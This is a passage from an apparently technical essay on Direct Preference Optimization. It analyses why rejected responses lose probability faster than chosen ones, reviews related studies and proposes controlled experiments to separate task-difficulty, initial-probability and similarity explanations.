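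In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected responses separately. They used a reward model to rank five responses to each prompt from best to worst, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. On UltraFeedback prompts, the model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 12.7 before DPO to 36.5 after training on pairs of the best and worst responses. The score fell only to 33.6 when the rejected response was the second-best instead of the worst, but to 25.8 when the chosen response was the second-worst instead of the best.

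Pairs with better chosen responses often have a wider quality gap too, so they also compared datasets with identical chosen responses and different gaps. Widening the gap added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen responses at a similar gap added 7.1 to 8.7 points.

If DPO worked almost entirely by teaching a model what to avoid, the quality of the rejected responses should matter more than it did here. The results therefore count against a strong form of premise 3. The study did not report log-probabilities, so the results do not show whether chosen responses became more likely. A model can learn the general qualities of chosen responses even as their exact wording becomes less likely.

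The source of the rejected responses mattered more than their quality. When the rejected responses in 10% of the data were sampled from the model itself, the score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. This fits the squeezing account, which predicts less harm when the model pushes down responses it might have written.

Pan and colleagues also analysed a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes every rejected one. For small β, they proved that the gradient is close to that of SFT with a penalty for leaving the reference model. The reason is that the pushes on unselected samples from the model cancel on average:

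Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = ∇ Σ π(y | x) = ∇ 1 = 0

Suppressing random samples of a model's own writing teaches it little, even when each one is easy to suppress. In an experiment that supports this, online DPO scored 37.6 and further SFT on the same chosen responses scored 35.8.

Another of their theorems states that DPO does not change the probability of a response absent from the data. This cannot hold in general, because when both responses in a pair lose probability, other responses must gain it.

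### Learning from wrong answers alone

The pushes no longer cancel if training suppresses only wrong samples. Xinyu Zhu and colleagues tested this in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) by penalising Qwen models for their own wrong solutions to mathematics problems, without rewarding correct ones. The models became more likely to solve a problem, both in a single attempt and in up to 256 attempts, and often matched models trained with standard reinforcement learning on both kinds of solution. Rewarding only correct solutions raised the chance of success in a single attempt but lowered it over many.

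These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that suppression is inherently harmful. Averaged over a model's own samples, penalising wrong answers moves the parameters in the direction −∇P(wrong). Since P(correct) = 1 − P(wrong), this is the same direction as ∇P(correct), so penalising wrong answers has the same average effect as rewarding correct ones.

Rewards and penalties differ in practice because each update uses only a few samples. A reward makes the sampled correct solutions more likely, and can take probability from other correct solutions. Penalizing the sampled wrong solutions shifts probability to other solutions according to the model's existing preferences. This could explain why penalties preserved more variety.

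The source of the wrong answers matters because, under the squeezing rule given earlier, another token gains probability only if its current probability exceeds the threshold Σ p² − p(rejected). When the model itself samples the rejected token, p(rejected) averages exactly Σ p², so the threshold averages zero and even unlikely alternatives can gain. An off-policy rejected token may have a probability near zero, which leaves the threshold close to Σ p², so only tokens that are already likely gain. Suppression can therefore spread probability among plausible alternatives in reinforcement learning but concentrate it on already likely tokens in off-policy DPO.

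On-policy data is not sufficient protection, since the harmful pairs in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment were also on-policy. Most of the rejected responses in that experiment were also refusals, so penalising them could make the model less likely to refuse. In the mathematics experiments, an automatic check against the known answer ensured that the penalised solutions were wrong, and the probability they lost could go to correct ones.

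## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Ordinary training data cannot separate the explanations cleanly, because chosen and rejected responses differ in several ways at once. One is often longer, SFT has often made the chosen one more likely, and the amount of overlap between them varies. Six experiments would vary these factors one at a time.

A useful quantity in all six is the rejected response's lead, meaning how much further it falls than the chosen response rises:

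lead = −(Δ⁺ + Δ⁻)

If the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 5 nats and that of the rejected one falls by 15, the margin is 20 nats and the lead (the rejected response's fall minus the chosen one's rise) is 10. If the chosen response instead falls by 5 nats and the rejected one falls by 25, the margin is still 20 but the lead is 30.

Under the task-difficulty view, the lead comes from the direction of the change, because lowering any response's probability is easier than raising it. Under the initial-probability explanation, it comes from the responses themselves, because after SFT the model assigns high probability to the chosen responses, and the probabilities of such responses change slowly. Similarity mainly explains why the probabilities of chosen responses fall at all. It doesn't create a lead in a small step, but if something else does, similar pairs build up more of that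 lead per nat of margin because their margins grow more slowly.

| Experiment | Task difficulty predicts | Initial probability predicts | Similarity predicts | Already run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the labels of matched pairs | Rejected response leads under both labellings | No lead under either | Chosen response falls only if gradients overlap and differ in length | No |
| Raise or lower one response | Lowering takes less training for every response | Large gap only for confident responses | Similar responses follow in both directions | In part |
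| Vary length | Lead changes with length | No lead at any length if both start equal | Chosen response falls more only as shared tokens increase | In part |
| Vary the chosen response's start | Lead persists at every start | Lead reverses when the chosen response starts less likely | Chosen response falls only in overlapping pairs | In part |
| Cap each token's change | Lead shrinks if a few tokens caused it | Lead shrinks mainly for confident responses | Chosen response still falls, a little at each shared token | No |
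| Use independent parameters | Rejected response still leads | Lead depends on starting confidence | Chosen response no longer falls | In part |

### One step on one pair, and on 64

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, ran a small experiment that isolates the effect of a single update. For each of 64 prompts, they prepared four responses. GPT-4o wrote the chosen response, the rejected response and an unrelated third, which people checked for differences in meaning and style. The team made the fourth by hand, as a close variant of the chosen response with synonyms, rewording and changes of punctuation.

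In one experiment, researchers first took one gradient step on a single pair, measured the result, and reset the model before the next pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probability of an unrelated response barely changed, while a close variant became more likely along with the chosen response. The researchers then took one step on all 64 pairs together, and many of the chosen responses became less likely.

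Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to semantic correlations between pairs, and the algebra supports part of this. For small steps, the whole batch changes a response by the sum of the changes that separate steps on each of the 64 pairs would cause. If a chosen response rises after a step on its own pair but falls in the batch, the other 63 pairs must lower it by more than its own pair raises it.

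Each of those pushes can be weak. Suppose each gradient has a part common to all 64 prompts and a part of its own. The common parts point in the same direction, with length 1 for chosen responses and 1.2 for rejected ones. The individual parts have length 3 and are orthogonal to everything else. In units of s, a chosen response's own pair raises it by 1 + 9 − 1.2 = 8.8. Each other pair lowers it by only 0.2, but the 63 other pairs together lower it by 12.6, so the response falls by 3.8 overall.

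The chosen response can therefore become less likely even when it is not especially similar to the rejected one. It is enough for rejected responses across the dataset to share some feature, such as a style, more strongly than chosen responses do. The result also counts against any explanation that needs many training steps, because the decline in token probabilities cannot accelerate within a single step.

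The experiment has two weaknesses as a test of similarity. The update formula adds the 64 gradients instead of averaging them, so the batch step may have been much larger than the single-pair steps, and large steps can lower log-probabilities through curvature alone. Repeating the experiment with smaller steps would show whether step size was responsible. The team also did not vary how closely the prompts were related. Comparing a batch of related prompts with a batch of unrelated ones would test their explanation directly.

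### Swapping the labels

To test whether direction matters, researchers could sample many responses from a model and keep pairs with the same length and nearly the same log-probability. They would then train two copies of the model, one with response A labeled as chosen and B as rejected, and the other with the labels swapped.

The lead is the rejected response's fall minus the chosen response's rise. Averaging it over the two runs separates the effect of direction from the effect of the responses, even when the responses are imperfectly matched. Suppose A rises by 2 nats and B falls by 18 in the first run, for a lead of 16. With the labels swapped, B rises by 14 and A falls by 6, for a lead of −8. The average, 4 nats, is due to direction. The other 12 nats of the original lead come from differences between A and B.

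The first small steps of the two runs must mirror each other, so an effect of direction can appear only later in training. Researchers should therefore record the lead at several margins, such as 1, 5, 20 and 50 nats. They would also need to allow for a decline that affects all responses, which they could measure on texts outside the training pairs, as Mouiche and Bahi did.

Equal log-probabilities do not guarantee gradients of equal length, so matching the gradient lengths directly would be stricter. Where good matches are scarce, experimenters could instead weight the two pushes in inverse proportion to their gradient lengths, as Yuan and colleagues propose. The change in the chosen response's log-probability is then proportional to one minus the cosine similarity between the two gradients, so a small step cannot lower it.

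No published study appears to swap the labels and leave everything else unchanged. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (2026) comes closest. It trains on 1,443 ordinary pairs and 282 reversed ones, in which a failed response becomes the chosen one. But each reversed pair also has a new prompt that fits the failed response, which changes the starting probabilities, and the same model trains on both kinds of pair.

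### Raising and lowering by the same amount

A more direct test of premise 2 would train on single responses instead of pairs. Researchers would train one copy of the model until a response's log-probability had risen by 10 nats, and another until it had fallen by 10. Both runs would use plain gradient descent with the same fixed step size, without the DPO weight that shrinks updates as the margin grows. Researchers would then compare how many steps each run took, how far the parameters moved, and how much the probabilities of paraphrases and of answers to unrelated prompts changed.

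Some difference between suppressing and boosting is unavoidable, so the results need a baseline. The table gives one for a single token with one competing token and its own logits. It shows how much more total push it takes to raise the token than to lower it by the same amount.

| Starting probability | Change (nats) | Push needed to raise, relative to lowering |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 1.2 times |
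| 0.50 | 0.5 | 3.8 times |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 1.01 times |

If a language model's results resemble this table, confidence and the size of the change explain the difference. The task-difficulty view would hold only if lowering a response's probability were clearly easier than raising it, even for responses whose tokens start out unlikely.

Random changes to the parameters would test the related idea that a response's probability has more ways to fall than to rise. About half of very small changes should lower the probability, and that share should rise as the changes get larger. The method in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* already makes such changes to a model's output layer and checks whether each one raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It uses the results to choose a direction for training, but the same check could be used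 to count how many changes lower a response's probability.

Several studies train on positive and negative examples separately, though none appears to match the changes in nats. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that the gradient from rewarded samples was 122% as long as the full gradient, and the gradient from penalised samples 92%. The penalised samples nevertheless determined more of the update's direction. Their gradient was at an average angle of 28.0° from the full gradient, compared with 40.5° for the rewarded samples. The two sets contained different solutions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of boosting versus suppressing.

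Lowering a response's probability can also take few steps but have large side effects, which a study that counted only steps would miss. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) tried to make a model forget certain texts using only gradient ascent on the usual training loss. The model's usefulness soon dropped to zero and it produced gibberish. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), training on penalties alone reproduced an early surge in response length, while training on rewards alone did not.

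Measuring the effects of boosting and suppressing responses together can hide both. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that under PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the positive and negative contributions largely cancelled on its measure of progress toward the final model, even though the gradients on both sides were sizeable.

### Length and independent parameters

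To test the effect of length, researchers could train on pairs in which both responses are 1, 10, 50, 200 or 500 tokens long. They would keep the mix of token probabilities similar across lengths and compare the results at the same margin.

Varying response length could separate two explanations for why suppression is easier than boosting. If suppression is easier because a long response has more ways to go wrong, its lead over boosting should grow with length. If it is easier because tokens fall faster as they become less likely and rise more slowly as they become more likely, the lead should shrink with length. A longer response spreads the same margin over more tokens, so each token moves less and this feedback has less effect.

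The size of the second effect is easy to calculate when parameters are independent. In the table, every token has one alternative and starts at a probability of 0.5, and training pushes chosen and rejected tokens equally until the margin reaches 20 nats.

| Tokens per response | Chosen (nats) | Rejected (nats) | Lead (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | −19.4 | 19 |
| 10 | +4.0 | −16.0 | 12 |
| 200 | +9.5 | −10.5 | 1 |

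For a 200-token response, feedback within each token's softmax produces almost no lead at this margin. A large lead in a real model would need another cause, such as very confident token predictions, a few tokens that move much further than the rest, or shared parameters.

The GPT-2 experiment by Yuan and colleagues covers part of this design, but its longer endings also gave the two answers more tokens in common. Adding versions whose endings have the same length but different wording would separate the effect of length from the effect of shared tokens. Experiments by Razin and colleagues have shown that the probability of a chosen response can fall even when the response is a single token.

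A full test with independent parameters would replace the network with a lookup table that holds separate logits for every prompt and every partial response. The table would start with probabilities copied from a real language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. With one pair per prompt, the chosen response cannot become less likely in the table. The upward push on the chosen response and the downward push on the rejected one cancel over any opening words they share. The chosen token rises where the responses diverge, and after that only upward pushes reach the chosen response. Any fall that appears in the network but not in the table must come from shared parameters. If suppression outpaces boosting in both, shared parameters are not needed to explain that gap.

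So far this has mostly been studied with toy models and proofs, such as Razin and colleagues' proof for models with a fixed hidden embedding. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* checks the squeezing effect in logistic regression, but with only the downward push. Neither starts from a real model's probabilities for long responses.

### Varying where the chosen response starts

Researchers have two practical ways to vary the chosen response's starting probability. They could sample many good answers to a prompt, select some to which the model assigns high probability and some to which it assigns low probability, and pair each with the same rejected response. Or they could keep the pairs fixed and train copies of the model on the chosen responses with different amounts of SFT, from zero to ten passes. Because the first method changes the text and the second changes the model, agreement between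 them would be more convincing than either result alone.

If initial probability explains the rejected response's lead, that lead should shrink as the chosen response's starting probability falls, and reverse once the chosen response starts well below the rejected one. If task difficulty explains it, the rejected response should keep its lead at every starting probability. If similarity explains it, the starting point can make the chosen response's probability fall only when the two responses' gradients overlap enough, so the experiment should include both overlapping and non-overlapping pairs.

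Yan and colleagues partly tested the effect of starting probabilities with their on-policy and off-policy runs. They varied these probabilities by taking responses from different sources, so the responses' style and quality changed too.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) reports results for GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, each trained on Anthropic-HH with three random seeds. When a model initially gave the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one, DPO rarely reversed the order before the model started to overfit, even though the loss kept falling. Starting differences can therefore persist through training. But a ranking does not show which response's probability changed, or by how much, so the experiment proposed here would have to record the change in each response's log-probability, in nats.

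### Limiting the change in each token

Capping the change in each token's log-probability would test whether suppression's lead over boosting depends on a few tokens whose probabilities collapse. With a cap of 0.5 nats per token, the log-probability of a 200-token response can still fall by 100 nats, which is more than enough for a margin of 20.

The loss needs a penalty on any token, in either response, whose log-probability moves more than 0.5 nats from the reference. If the loss only ignored changes beyond that limit, training would stop pushing rejected tokens down once they reached it, but chosen tokens could still fall past it, because they fall even though the loss pushes them up.

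If the lead disappears under the cap, a few tokens caused it. If the chosen response's probability still falls by small amounts at many tokens it shares with the rejected response, that would favour the similarity explanation. If the fall also disappears under the cap, the result would be harder to interpret, because overlapping gradients could also have caused the large changes at the outlier tokens.

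Existing methods change how much tokens count in the loss but do not limit how far their probabilities can move. *GAW-PO* gives each rejected token a weight between zero and one, with lower weights where a penalty seems likely to interfere with preferred behaviour. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* removes frequent tokens from the loss but keeps them in the model's input. The probability of a token with a small weight can still fall substantially if training continues or other updates affect it.

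DPO's KL constraint on whole sequences does not effectively prevent extreme changes in individual tokens either, according to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024). The paper compared fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B with their reference model and averaged the change in log-probability for each token in the vocabulary. A small share of tokens had extreme changes, some averaging around −10 nats.

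### Confounds

SFT on the chosen responses before preference tuning raises their starting probability, so every experiment needs a version without it. An SFT term in the preference-tuning loss can hide displacement completely. The loss in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) included a term that supports the chosen response. Rejected responses ended with an implicit reward of −14.2, while the reward of chosen ones stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. This looks like almost pure suppression, but according to the paper, nobody has tested whether displacement would appear without the supporting term.

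The stopping time can change the apparent strength of the asymmetry within a single run. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs from Anthropic-HH and recorded these average log-probabilities:

| Passes over the data | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 |

The rejected responses fell 2.3 times as far as the chosen ones between passes 1 and 100, and 3.7 times as far between passes 100 and 1,000, so the measured asymmetry depends on when training stops. Stopping early can even hide the decline in the chosen responses. In the image-and-text models from *ACPO*, the chosen reward under DPO fell markedly only after step 1,000. Comparing runs at equal margins avoids much of this problem.

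Comparing runs at equal margins also helps control for β, which determines how long a pair keeps influencing training. The weight DPO gives a pair falls to 0.1 at a margin of about 22 nats when β is 0.1, but only at about 220 nats when β is 0.01. Two runs with different β can therefore be at very different stages after the same number of steps. Researchers should still repeat each experiment with several values of β, because β also changes how much weight each pair gets relative to the others.

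The cleanest control is to use chosen and rejected responses of equal length, because more tokens usually mean a larger gradient. Length-normalised losses do not remove the problem, since they also change how strongly the loss pushes on each response. Under SimPO, if the chosen response has twice as many tokens as the rejected one, the push on its total log-probability is half as strong as the push on the rejected response's.

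Finally, studies need to state whether they measure probabilities or log-probabilities, which recent surveys still confuse. DPO's gradients with respect to the chosen and rejected log-probabilities are always equal in size, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states as a proposition that the rejected one is larger whenever the chosen response is more likely. A study that starts from that proposition would treat an artefact of the units as evidence for task difficulty.

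### A result that would refute the task-difficulty view

The label swap is the clearest test. After subtracting the general decline, researchers would compare the average lead over the two labellings with the lead in ordinary runs at the same margin. If the average is only a small fraction of the ordinary lead, ease of suppression fails as an explanation of ordinary training. In Mouiche and Bahi's Pythia run, for example, the rejected responses led by 38 nats at a margin of 14. If matched, swapped pairs from that model showed an average lead of only 1 or 2 nats, ease of suppression could not be the main cause.

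Some lead may remain because the softmax makes large falls somewhat easier than large rises, so the separate raising and lowering runs are needed to confirm the result. If raising and lowering take nearly the same number of steps for changes of the size that DPO produces, premise 2 is false in the sense that matters for training. If lowering takes far fewer steps but the swapped pairs show little lead, premise 2 is true but does not explain what DPO does.

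Suppression could be easier than boosting even if the probability of chosen responses rose in a particular run, fell further in similar pairs or recovered under a modified loss. This view would gain strong support if the rejected response's probability changed much more than the chosen one's, whichever of the two was labelled rejected, across several models and with no SFT on either response.
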